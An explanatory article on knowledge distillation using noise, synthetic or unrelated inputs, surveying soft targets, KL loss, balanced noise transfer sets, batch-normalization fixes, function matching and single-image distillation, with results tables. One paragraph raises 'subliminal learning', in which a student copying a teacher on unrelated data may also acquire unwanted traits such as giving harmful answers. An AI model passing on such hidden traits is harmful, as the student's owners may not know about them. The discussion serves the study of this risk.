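# Distillation through noise, synthetic or unrelated inputs

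## What distillation is and why the inputs need not be real data

Distillation, or knowledge distillation, is a machine learning technique in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to shrink models. A large neural network, or an ensemble (a group of networks whose predictions are averaged), may be accurate but run too slowly or require too much computation for a phone, and a small network that imitates it closely enough can replace it. *Knowledge Distillation*, a survey by Gou, Yu and colleagues (2020), separates methods that copy the teacher's final outputs from methods that also copy the activity of its inner layers or the relations between layers. The plain version copies only the outputs.

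That version needs a teacher, whose weights stay fixed; a student, which may be smaller or have a different design; and a transfer set, the inputs on which the student learns to imitate the teacher. For each input, both models compute their outputs, and an optimizer adjusts the student's weights to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. The inputs need no labels, because the teacher's outputs serve as the targets. A teacher produces an output for any input of the right shape, including a photograph of something it has no category for or a square of random pixels.

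This makes it conceivable to copy a model without its training data, which may be private, lost or too large to transfer. Researchers call this data-free distillation. It usually relies on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the teacher's training data.

### Logits, soft targets and the loss

An image classifier ends in a row of raw scores, one for each category. These scores are its logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave distillation its name, wrote the function with an extra dial, the temperature T:

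pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for category i, and the sum in the denominator runs over all categories. T is normally 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher gives a picture the logits 4, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and truck. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and at T = 2 they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

These full sets of probabilities are the soft targets. A hard label keeps only the teacher's chosen or sampled answer, here "cat", and drops the rest. (Hinton and colleagues use "hard targets" for something different, the true labels in the training data.) The dropped probabilities matter because they show how the teacher generalizes. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still a much larger chance than of being a carrot. One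 handwritten 2 may get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 may get the reverse. At T = 1 such probabilities are too small to have much influence on training, and a higher temperature makes them large enough to matter. The student trains at the same high temperature and uses T = 1 afterwards.

The usual measure of the gap between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's,

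KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ (ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ)

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. The table compares three students with the teacher above at T = 2.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | KL from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | – |
| Untrained student, all answers equal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.266 |
| Student with dog and truck swapped | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.155 |
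| Perfect copy | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 |

For the untrained student, the three terms of the sum are 0.460, −0.076 and −0.118, which add up to 0.266. The swapped student answers "cat" like the teacher, so the KL loss distinguishes it from the perfect copy but the hard label "cat" does not. Hinton and colleagues derived the gradient of the KL loss on each student logit as (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. For the swapped student this is 0 on cat, about −0.08 on dog and +0.08 on truck, so the next training step raises the dog logit and lowers the truck logit.

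At very high temperatures, if both models' logits average zero on each input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit zᵢ approaches (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), where vᵢ is the teacher's logit and N is the number of categories. Minimizing the loss then amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the logits. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained on that squared difference directly. They pointed out that the logits (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10) yield identical probabilities, so converting logits to probabilities loses some information about the teacher.

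Many recipes add a second term to the loss that trains the student to match the true labels. Wang and Yoon (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence*, write the standard objective as a weighted sum of this term and the imitation term. Random noise has no true labels, so only the imitation term applies.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A student's accuracy is how often it is right, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same output as its teacher. A student can have high fidelity and still be inaccurate if its teacher is inaccurate. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small digit classifier trained on only 200 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which reached 84% to 86% accuracy. The researchers distilled it into a network with the same architecture,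 using the 60,000 MNIST training images and up to about 698,000 more from EMNIST, a larger collection that adds handwritten letters. With enough examples, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images, but its accuracy stayed at the teacher's level. The result is also an early hint that unrelated inputs can be useful for distillation, because a digit classifier has no right answer for a letter.

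A student can also be accurate without closely matching its teacher. When the same team distilled a much deeper network, a ResNet-56, into an identical one on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), agreement between the two stayed below 80% even with the largest transfer set they tried. With a small transfer set, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it did not copy the teacher exactly.

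Raw agreement between two models also depends on their accuracies. If three unrelated models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the first and third can agree on at most 60% of the questions, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a control student on a different, independent teacher and measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. In many of their CIFAR-100 tests, the control agreed with the original teacher nearly as often as the real student did, so the real student and its teacher agreed largely because both were right.

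### A linear example

Hinton and colleagues suggested regarding a model's knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", in other words as a function. A function has a value at every input, including meaningless ones, and those values are sometimes enough to determine the function, so a student can learn something useful from them.

In a simple case, the teacher takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes 2x₁ − x₂, so its weights are (2, −1). The student has the same form with unknown weights (a, b). On the input (1, 1) the teacher outputs 1, so matching it requires a + b = 1. On (1, −1) the teacher outputs 3, so a − b = 3. The only solution is a = 2, b = −1. The student now matches the teacher on every possible input, and neither of the two inputs had to resemble the teacher's training data. Two random inputs would almost certainly have worked as well.

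If the inputs are instead (1, 0) and (2, 0), the outputs are 2 and 4. Both equations give a = 2, and neither involves b. Gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the input, so an input whose second entry is 0 never changes the second weight. A student whose weights start at (0, 5) ends at (2, 5). It matches the teacher exactly on the transfer set, but on the input (0, 1) it returns 5 where the teacher returns −1.

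Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved the general version for linear classifiers. If the model has d weights and the transfer set contains d linearly independent inputs, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly. With fewer, it recovers only the projection of those weights onto the data span, the set of all weighted sums of the inputs. Exact recovery of a linear classifier of 28-by-28-pixel images therefore requires 784 linearly independent noise images.

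Their formula has no term for the student's starting point, which is correct if the student starts at zero. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) adds this term for the one-layer case, where the student ends at its starting weights plus the projection of the gap between teacher and student onto the data span. For example, if the teacher's weights are (2, −1) and the student starts at (0, 0) and trains only on the input (1, 1), the gap is (2, −1) and its projection is (0.5, 0.5), so the student ends at (0.5, 0.5). The sum of its weights now matches the teacher's, but their difference is still zero because training on (1, 1) doesn't change it. The second weight moved away from the teacher's −1, from 0 to 0.5, but the student's overall distance from the teacher fell from 2.24 to 2.12.

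The transfer inputs therefore have to exercise the parts of the function that one wants to copy, but they do not have to look like real data. Whatever they do not exercise keeps its starting value in the student, so a student that initially agrees with the teacher in some direction keeps that agreement even if no transfer input exercises that direction.

### Why this is not a proof for deep networks

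The first lesson is weaker for deep networks because they are not linear. A linear function's values far from the real data determine its values near them, but a typical deep network is built from units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose a teacher computes 2 · max(0, x − 1) and a student computes w · max(0, x − 1). For every x below 1, both output 0 whatever w is, so training on a million such inputs doesn't change w. At x = 3 the teacher outputs 4 and the student outputs 2w, so they disagree unless w is already 2. Random noise may or may not push a real network's units past the thresholds that matter for photographs, and the number of noise inputs alone can't tell us whether it does.

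Each weight in a deep network affects the outputs for many inputs, so an update computed on noise also changes the student's outputs on photographs. This can move the student closer to the teacher or further away. Wang and Yoon wrote in 2020 that there was no commonly agreed theory of how distillation transfers knowledge.

In practice, a deep student often fails to reach the best available solution, which the linear student always reaches. Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-20, a smaller relative of the ResNet-56, into another network of the same architecture, so a perfect match was possible. Agreement on the transfer set itself was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. They then started students from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Students with a teacher share of 25% or less settled on a poor solution, while those with 37.5% reached nearly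 100% agreement. The starting point therefore matters in deep networks, though only a start near the finished teacher helped here. Students that began from the teacher's own initial weights agreed with it on 77.1% of test images, against 77.2% for students with a random start. These were ordinary photographs, so the result leaves open whether a shared start matters for something narrower.

When they added noise or out-of-distribution images to the transfer set for a CIFAR-100 student, the student did worse on every measure than with ordinary crops and flips of the real images, even though in theory any extra inputs should help to determine the teacher's function. They attributed this to harder optimization. Because they added the noise to real data, we can't infer from this test what a student can learn from noise alone.

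### Early history, and the question of traits

The idea of labeling made-up inputs with a network's own outputs is older than the term distillation. Robins (1995) wanted to stop networks from forgetting an old task while they trained on a new one. His method, pseudorehearsal, feeds random inputs to the network before the new training starts, records its outputs, and mixes these pairs with the new data, so that the network serves as its own teacher. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) used synthetic inputs for model compression, because fresh unlabeled data is often scarce once the teacher has trained. Ba and Caruana report that the small networks in that work had a thousandth of the parameters of the ensembles they mimicked and were often just as accurate. Ba and Caruana recommend a transfer set that is much larger than the training set and excludes the training points, where the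 teacher is more likely to have overfit.

Hinton and colleagues then made the method popular. On MNIST, their large network made 67 test errors, and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. Training the small network to also match the large network's soft targets, at a temperature of 20, reduced its errors to 74. When they removed every 3 from the transfer set, the student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly, once they had raised its bias (a constant added to the score) for that digit.

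All this work tries to copy a skill that somebody wanted copied. A model also has traits, meaning behavioral tendencies such as naming a favorite animal or giving harmful answers, which the student's owner may not want or even know about. The question is when a student that imitates its teacher on unrelated inputs acquires the teacher's traits along with its skills, and whether the experiments on copying skills gave good reason to expect that. For linear models, there is an exact result for when this happens. The student acquires a trait only to the extent that the transfer inputs have components along the directions in which it differs from the teacher. For deep networks, only experiments can show whether traits transfer, and researchers call the effect, where they find it, subliminal learning.

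## Image classifiers copied from random noise and unrelated datasets

A linear student needs only enough independent inputs, whatever they look like. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty, 2020) tests how far this holds for deep image classifiers. It compares students distilled on random noise, computer-rendered scenes and unrelated photographs with students distilled on the real training images.

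### Teachers, students and transfer sets

For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing and accessories in ten categories), the teacher was LeNet-5, a small early image network, and the student was a slimmer LeNet-5. For CIFAR-10, which has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-100 but only ten categories, the teacher was the larger AlexNet and the student was a slimmer AlexNet. For CIFAR-100, the teacher was an Inception-v3 and the student was a ResNet-18.

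The noise images had pixel values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-100, the researchers built their balanced noise set from Gaussian noise instead because that was faster. The rendered scenes came from Clevr, which has 70,000 images, and Mid-Air, a dataset made for drone flight. The photographs came from SVHN, which has 73,257 house numbers cropped from street views, and TinyImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 categories.

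Each transfer set was about as large as the teacher's own training set, at most 50,000 or 60,000 images. The students trained on the imitation term alone, so any accuracy above chance came from the teacher. Chance accuracy is 10% on the ten-category tasks and 1% on CIFAR-100.

### Most noise falls into a few categories

Classifiers assign noise images to categories unevenly. The MNIST teacher labeled 29,280 of 60,000 noise images as 8 and 233 as 1. The Fashion-MNIST teacher put 87% of its noise images in two categories and none in two others. The CIFAR-10 teacher put 49,971 of 50,000 noise images in one category and none in six others. The same teacher also labeled unrelated photographs unevenly, putting 27,073 of 50,000 house numbers in one category and 23 in another.

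This is a problem for the student. If it gives the same answer to every noise image, it already agrees with 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 teacher's answers. The soft targets still vary a little from image to image, but they contain little about where the teacher draws the boundaries between the other nine categories. Nayak and colleagues therefore built transfer sets that cover all the teacher's categories about equally:

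1. Choose a size N for the transfer set and divide it by the number of categories. For CIFAR-10 this gives a quota of 5,000 images per category.
2. Take a random image from an unrelated dataset, run it through the teacher and note the category with the highest probability.
3. If that category is below its quota, keep the image. Otherwise throw it away.
4. When the dataset runs out, continue with the next one.
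5. Stop when every quota is full or no images remain, and distill on the images kept.

Only the teacher's label determines which quota an image counts toward, so an image in the truck quota need not look like a truck. Each image takes one pass through the teacher, which is far less computation than optimizing images from the teacher, the main alternative at the time. Balancing noise can still take a lot of sampling. The teacher assigned 13 of the 50,000 noise images to one CIFAR-10 category, and at that rate, collecting 5,000 images for it would take about 19 million draws.

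The team also tested whether coverage matters using real CIFAR-10 photographs, keeping the transfer set at about 10,000 images and varying the number of categories. With two categories the student reached 19.56% accuracy, about what it would get by classifying those two correctly and the other eight incorrectly. With four, six, eight and ten categories it reached 34.50%, 46.08%, 58.94% and 71.24%. Hinton and colleagues had found that a student could recognize 3s without having trained on any, but their transfer set lacked only one digit of ten.

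### Results from easy to hard tasks

The table shows student accuracy in percent. Augmentation means random changes to the images during training, here scaling, rotation, flipping and added pixel noise.

| Transfer set | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.62 | 33.49 | 14.38 | 2.09 |
| Noise, balanced | 92.88 | 70.15 | 31.30 | 5.40 |
| Noise, balanced and augmented | 95.76 | 74.33 | 67.40 | 18.20 |
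| Rendered scenes, balanced and augmented | 98.53 | 83.38 | 75.76 | 22.28 |
| House numbers and TinyImageNet, balanced and augmented | 98.96 | 84.75 | 79.19 | 67.18 |
| Real training images | 99.25 | 89.66 | 81.78 | 69.65 |
| Teacher | 99.34 | 90.84 | 83.03 | 79.05 |

Students trained on noise do worse as the task gets harder. The best reaches 96% of its teacher's accuracy on MNIST, 82% on Fashion-MNIST, 81% on CIFAR-10 and 23% on CIFAR-100. Students trained on unrelated photographs do much better, reaching 85% of the teacher's accuracy on CIFAR-100. Unrelated photographs also worked with stronger networks. A ResNet-18 student of a ResNet-34 teacher reached 92.92% on CIFAR-10 with unrelated photographs and 94.34% with the real CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.58% for the teacher.

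Nayak and colleagues attribute the gain from augmentation to better coverage of rare categories. The numbers leave room for another reason.

On CIFAR-10, augmentation without balancing raised the accuracy of a student trained on noise from 14.38% to 47.50%, while balancing without augmentation raised it only to 31.30%. Scaling or rotating a noise image blends neighboring pixels into soft patches, which may activate more of the teacher network than pure static does.

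Balancing with photographs also changes both the content of the transfer set and its label counts. A further CIFAR-10 test, without augmentation, helps to separate the two effects. House numbers alone gave 40.46%. Filling the missing categories with noise raised this to 46.77%, with Mid-Air scenes to 49.65%, and with TinyImageNet photographs to 64.90%. Balance helped in every case, but most of the improvement with photographs came from the kind of image added.

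TinyImageNet may share a few categories with CIFAR-10, which would make it less unrelated than it seems. The team therefore replaced it with datasets that share none. House numbers and celebrity faces gave 75.87%, and adding pictures of fruits and vegetables gave 76.33%. The overlap therefore explains at most a few points of the 79.19%. (Other researchers later used pictures of food to teach a student pet breeds.)

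Fang, Song and colleagues (2019) found the same decline with noise in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, with accuracies of 74.7% on MNIST, 10.1% on CIFAR-10 and 1.5% on CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR results are about chance. Street scenes from the unrelated Cityscapes dataset gave 44.5% on CIFAR-10 and 13.3% on CIFAR-100, so unrelated photographs vary a lot in usefulness. They argue that random inputs covering the whole input space would in principle be enough to make two models identical, but that the space is far too large to sample. A small CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and choosing them at random almost never produces anything like a photograph.

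In *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained students on uniform noise, using only the teacher's hard labels. The student reached 96.54% accuracy on MNIST but only 42.05% on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, where its teacher had 95.47%. On the paper's harder datasets, accuracy was close to chance. The gap between the two digit sets suggests that accuracy depends on more than the number and difficulty of the categories.

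### Why noise fails in deep networks

Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which keep the activations inside the network on a steady scale. For each unit, such a layer computes

ĥ = γ · (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where h is the unit's activation, μ and σ² are a mean and a variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned numbers that set the scale and center of the result. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. Afterwards the layer uses stored averages from the training data, which are its batch-normalization statistics.

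Those stored averages are wrong for noise. Suppose a unit's activations had a mean of 3 and a variance of 4 on the training photographs, but have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on noise. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer turns the noise activations into values with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the next operation sets negative values to zero, only about one noise image in 740 produces a nonzero output. The unit outputs zero for the rest, and the student can't learn what it does. If the layer used the mean and variance of the noise batch instead, the values would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and about half would be positive.

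Raikwar and Mishra (2022), in *Discovering and Overcoming Limitations of Noise-engineered Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, identified this shift as the main obstacle. In a late layer of a ResNet-34 teacher, they found that most units had average activations close to zero on noise. Their fix is to make the teacher's batch-normalization layers use the statistics of the current noise batch. The teacher's weights stay the same. They drew every pixel from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and compared the two settings:

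| Task | Teacher | Student, real images | Student, noise, stored statistics | Student, noise, batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.29 | 92.74 | 13.18 | 87.11 |
| SVHN | 94.48 | 95.75 | 45.03 | 92.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 74.1 | 1.2 | 65.7 |
| Food101 (food photographs) | 73.4 | 67.6 | 0.9 | 54.16 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are averages of three runs and the others come from single runs, but the differences are far too large for that to matter. On CIFAR-10 the teacher's weights and the type of noise were the same in both settings, so the earlier failure did not show that noise is uninformative. The same shift may also have partly caused the lopsided category counts, since this method works without any balancing. The gap to distillation on real images still grows as the datasets get harder, from about 3 points on SVHN to 13 on Food101. One reason may be that the correction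 matches each unit's mean and variance but not how units vary together.

The fix has a drawback for the student. *The Knowledge Within* (2019) had already warned that distillation on Gaussian samples adapts a network's batch-normalization layers to those samples, so the network fails on real data. Raikwar and Mishra also found that their student was almost at chance on real images when it used statistics stored from noise. It worked when it processed real test images in large batches, or after they had updated its stored statistics with 20 batches of 16 real images. This requires no labels or weight updates, but the student needs a few hundred real images before it can classify them one at a time.

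Training on noise also gave the student a useful start. A MobileNetV2 student trained on only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images reached 43.17% accuracy. The same architecture reached 82.47% when trained on noise alone, and 86.11% after further training on that 1%.

*Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* (2021) found that noise and natural images remain distinct in a network's deeper layers, and its method normalizes the two separately. Normalizing a mixed batch with a single mean and variance suits neither kind of input, which may have contributed to the losses Stanton and colleagues found when they added noise to real images.

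### Noise with structure, and networks without batch normalization

The correction needs batch-normalization layers, which newer image models often lack. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another through an operation called attention, use a different kind of normalization that stores no training statistics. Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus (2026) point out in *IDeaL* that the batch-normalization methods therefore do not carry over easily. They also note that all patches of a Gaussian noise image look alike to a transformer, so attention has little to relate.

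One study distilled four vision transformers into one student and compared Gaussian noise with images from simple generating programs. The best program was Dead Leaves, which fills an image with overlapping random shapes. Its images still worked less well than real photographs, so the researchers adjusted the pixels to make the teachers' representations of different patches, and of different images, as dissimilar as possible. With a million of these adjusted images, the student beat the weakest of its teachers on every task except ImageNet, the dataset on which the teachers had trained. With only 1,000, it matched or beat a student trained on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

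Vo and colleagues also add structure to noise. For a 32-by-32 image, they draw random grids of 1-by-1, 2-by-2 and so on up to 32-by-32 pixels, enlarge them to full size and blend them to get patterns at every scale. They then rotate, warp and crop these images and combine pieces of different ones. On Imagenette, a ten-category set of larger photographs, their method beat its strongest competitor by 21.31 points. The method also trains an intermediate student to supply soft targets, so the images may not account for the whole gain.

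### Copying one block at a time

Depth also makes it harder to copy a network using noise. In *Neighbourhood Distillation*, Shao, Moroz and colleagues (2020) split a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 into blocks of two layers. They fed Gaussian noise directly into each block and trained a matching student block to reproduce its output, then joined the student blocks into one network. That network reached 91.51% accuracy, against 91.60% for a network of the same design trained on the real labeled images. When they distilled the whole network at once on noise, the student reached 16.00%.

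They explain this by noting that shallow functions are simpler, so they are easier to learn from noise. Feeding noise into each block separately also keeps a distortion in one block from reaching the next during training. They also found that a trained network loses almost no accuracy when every block has small errors, so the copies did not have to be perfect.

The student's accuracy fell as its inner layers were narrowed, from 88.78% at 90% of their original width to 80.64% at 75% and 53.40% at 50%. A half-width network trained on real labels reached 90.17%, so the small network had enough capacity for the task. A likely reason for the drop is that a full-size block can match the teacher's block on all inputs, while a smaller one can only approximate it, and training on noise makes the approximation accurate on noise at the expense of the activations that photographs produce.

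Distillation is easier when the student starts close to its teacher. According to Raikwar and Mishra, Gaussian noise worked well in *The Knowledge Within* when the student had the same architecture as the teacher, started from a lower-precision copy of its weights, and kept the teacher's batch-normalization parameters frozen. That student also trained block by block, so the result does not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

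### When the mismatch is useful

Random network distillation, a method for exploration in reinforcement learning, relies on a student failing to match its teacher on unfamiliar inputs. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses this failure to encourage a game-playing agent to seek out situations it has not met before. The teacher, called the target, is a fixed network with random weights. The student, called the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the game screens the agent visits. The predictor's squared error on a new screen serves as a reward for the agent, and is low for familiar screens and high for unusual ones.

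"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" trains a predictor network to match the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized network, and uses the predictor's error as a reward for novelty. In a first test on MNIST, the predictor trained on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, with the total number of images fixed. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training images rose. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, an agent that received only the novelty reward consistently found more than half of the rooms. An agent that also received the game's own rewards often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

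This is consistent with the successes with noise. The exploration method needs the predictor's error to be larger on new inputs than on familiar ones, while a copied classifier only needs its highest score to fall on the right category often enough. A student can meet both conditions. The targets also differ, since the exploration method's target is a random network, which has not learned any task that a student could copy.

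Burda and colleagues considered the objection that a good enough optimizer might find a predictor that matches the target on every input, which would remove the reward. Such a predictor exists, because they chose a deterministic target that the predictor can represent, so neither randomness nor lack of capacity explains the remaining error. Ordinary gradient descent did not find the perfect match from the inputs it had. A predictor that started with the target's weights would have no error on any input, so the method also depends on the two networks starting with different weights.

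## Function matching: heavy augmentation, food pictures and a single photograph

Scaling and rotating noise made it a much better transfer set, and distorting real photographs helps too. In *Knowledge Distillation: A Good Teacher Is Patient and Consistent*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) distorted photographs heavily and trained for much longer than usual. They treat distillation as function matching. The teacher and student are two functions, and training should make them agree on as many inputs as possible, even meaningless ones.

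The main teacher was a ResNet-152x2, which has 152 layers at double width. It was trained on ImageNet-21k, a large and varied collection of photographs, and then trained further on each task. The student was a ResNet-50, which needs about a tenth of the computation. Both networks used group normalization, which stores no training statistics, so they could not have the mismatch with stored statistics that ruined teachers' outputs on noise. The loss was only the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions, without true labels.

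### Four ways to feed the two networks

Beyer and colleagues compared four set-ups:

- Fixed teacher: the teacher processes each image once, and the student trains on randomly cropped versions of the image with the stored outputs as targets. This saves computation because the teacher is the expensive network.
- Independent views: the teacher and the student each receive their own random crop of the same image.
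- Same view: both networks receive the same random crop.
- Function matching: both networks receive the same crop, blended with a crop of another image.

The blending is called mixup. For two images x and x′ it computes

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Beyer and colleagues drew λ uniformly, so an even double exposure of two photographs was as likely as an almost untouched one. Most of these blends look like nothing a camera would produce, and the researchers used them for that reason, to get inputs outside the range of natural images.

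A person could not sensibly label many of these inputs. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn and the random crop contains only grass. The label "dog" is wrong for the crop. The fixed teacher's stored output, say 0.95 for dog, is wrong too, because the teacher would output something else for the grass. If both networks receive the crop, the target is whatever the teacher outputs for it, perhaps 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for sheep. Those probabilities may describe the crop poorly, but they are the teacher's exact output for that input, so a student that matches them has copied the teacher's function at one more point.

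Mixup adds information for a related reason. The unit from the first section computes 2 · max(0, x − 1), so it outputs 0 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 3. The average of those outputs is 2, but the unit outputs 1 at the halfway input, x = 1.5. Ordinary mixup averages the labels, so it would teach the student 2 for that input. Function matching runs the teacher on the blended input and teaches the student 1. If the teacher were linear, the two values would be equal and the blend would add no information.

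### Long training

On Flowers102, which has 1,020 training photographs of 102 kinds of flower, students with a fixed teacher reached a much lower loss on the training images than the other students but did worse on new images. Students whose views were chosen independently of the teacher's also levelled off below those that saw the same views as the teacher. Function matching gave the best students but needed long training. The student's accuracy was 77.51% after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), 92.83% after 10,000 and 96.93% after a million, against 97.82% for the teacher. The student did not overfit even in the million-epoch run.

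On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training photographs, the team ran three of the set-ups and left out independent views. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first row is a ResNet-50 trained on the true labels without a teacher.

| Set-up | 300 epochs | 1,200 epochs | 4,800 epochs | 9,600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 78.08 | 78.15 | 76.59 | – |
| Fixed teacher | 77.76 | 78.11 | 77.56 | 76.95 |
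| Same view | 80.08 | 81.15 | 81.58 | 81.76 |
| Function matching | 80.30 | 81.54 | 82.18 | 82.31 |

The teacher's accuracy was 83.0%, and the best student came within 0.7 points of it with a tenth of the compute. Training with a fixed teacher worked no better than training on plain labels, and both got worse with long training. Function matching was behind the same-view set-up at 30 epochs (73.89% against 74.95%) and needed a few hundred epochs to overtake it, which may be why earlier researchers with shorter schedules missed its value.

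The starting weights mattered less with longer training. A student that started from a trained ResNet-50 was more than 2 points better in short runs, but one that started from random weights caught up at about 1,200 epochs and was slightly ahead at 4,800. The trained weights did not come from the teacher, so this comparison does not test shared initialization.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) looked for the same benefit from long training in language models and did not find it. On a large amount of text, distillation with the best choice of teacher only matched ordinary training on the same amount, and distillation with other teachers did worse. One difference is that photographs for training image students are limited and have to be distorted to provide new inputs, whereas text for language models is plentiful.

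### Food pictures for a pet classifier

If distillation only has to match two functions, the images could in principle show anything. Beyer and colleagues tested this with two teachers, one for the Pets dataset (37 breeds of cat and dog) and one for SUN397 (397 kinds of scene, such as rooms and landscapes). They distilled each teacher on three transfer sets: its own kind of image, ImageNet photographs, and Food101 (food photographs in 101 categories). All runs otherwise used the same recipe of shared views, mixup and long training.

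A student trained without labels or animal pictures, using only the pet teacher's probabilities for food pictures, classified roughly 30% of pets correctly, compared with about 91% for the teacher and 2.7% for guessing. Food101 has about 68,000 training images and Pets has 3,312, so a shortage of images does not explain the gap between student and teacher. More likely, food pictures activate the teacher's general detectors for edges, colors and textures but rarely the combinations that separate one terrier from another. The teacher's earlier training on ImageNet-21k may also have helped the student, since it made food pictures less unlike the teacher's training data than if the teacher had trained on pets alone.

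Distilling on ImageNet photographs worked as well, or almost as well, as distilling on the teachers' own kind of image, though it sometimes needed extra-long training. ImageNet includes more than 120 kinds of dog, so it overlaps heavily with the pet teacher's real data, and the result supports a weaker claim about unrelated images than the food experiment does.

Later work also found that results depend on how closely the transfer images relate to the teacher's domain. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026), where a student learns from several teachers in turn, adding bird photographs to the transfer set raised accuracy on a 20-category version of CIFAR-100 from 61.94% to 67.02%. Adding MNIST digits could make the student worse than adding nothing. *Mosaicking to Distill* (2021) tries to avoid this problem by taking unrelated images apart and assembling the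 pieces into new images that resemble the teacher's domain.

### Crops of one photograph

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, reduced the transfer set to a single picture. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one large picture. The largest they used had 2,560 by 1,920 pixels.
2. Cut out a random square whose side is half the picture's shorter side. Inside it, pick a random region covering anything from 0.2% to all of its area, and resize that region.
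3. Rotate, shear and flip the result, trim it to the size the networks expect and, half of the time, change its colors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is a full set of images.
5. Distill a student with random starting weights on this set, at a temperature of 8. Both networks receive the same image, with further distortions including mixup or CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

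The method needs only the teacher's outputs, so it also works on a model that can be queried but not inspected. Asano and Saeed used the consistent views from Beyer and colleagues but lacked the compute for the same training schedules, so they trained for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR and 200 on ImageNet.

In the CIFAR experiments, the teacher and student were both WideResNet-40-4s, which are ResNets with extra-wide layers. Students trained on crops of a single picture of jungle animals reached 94.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.80% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.26% and 78.06% for students trained on the real training images. For the CIFAR-100 teacher, the single picture worked better than 10,000 real photographs from CIFAR-10, which gave 72.95%.

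For ImageNet, the teacher was a ResNet-18 with 69.5% accuracy, and the transfer set came from a single photograph of a city street in Japan, which shows almost none of the 1,000 categories. A ResNet-50 student reached 66.2%, and a ResNet-50 of double width reached 69.0%. Both students were much larger than their teacher, whereas compression uses a smaller student. With a stronger ResNet-50 teacher, a ResNet-50 student reached only 55.5%.

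The method also worked on audio, though less well. Distilling with crops of one five-minute clip gave 84.19% accuracy at recognizing 12 spoken keywords, compared with 94.86% using the real recordings.

### Which picture works

The choice of picture made a large difference. The table gives student accuracy in percent for five sources. The CIFAR students are smaller WideResNets than the ones above, and the ImageNet students are ResNet-50s after 30 epochs.

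| Source picture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.30 | 19.50 | 0.1 |
| Galaxies, from the Hubble telescope | 88.18 | 39.68 | – |
| Bridge | 92.24 | 57.87 | 40.0 |
| City street | 93.13 | 64.85 | 52.2 |
| Jungle animals | 93.28 | 66.12 | – |

Pictures dense with detail did best. When Asano and Saeed tried 23 more pictures on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose roughly with JPEG file size, which is small for pictures with large plain areas. File size accounted for about two fifths of the variation in accuracy.

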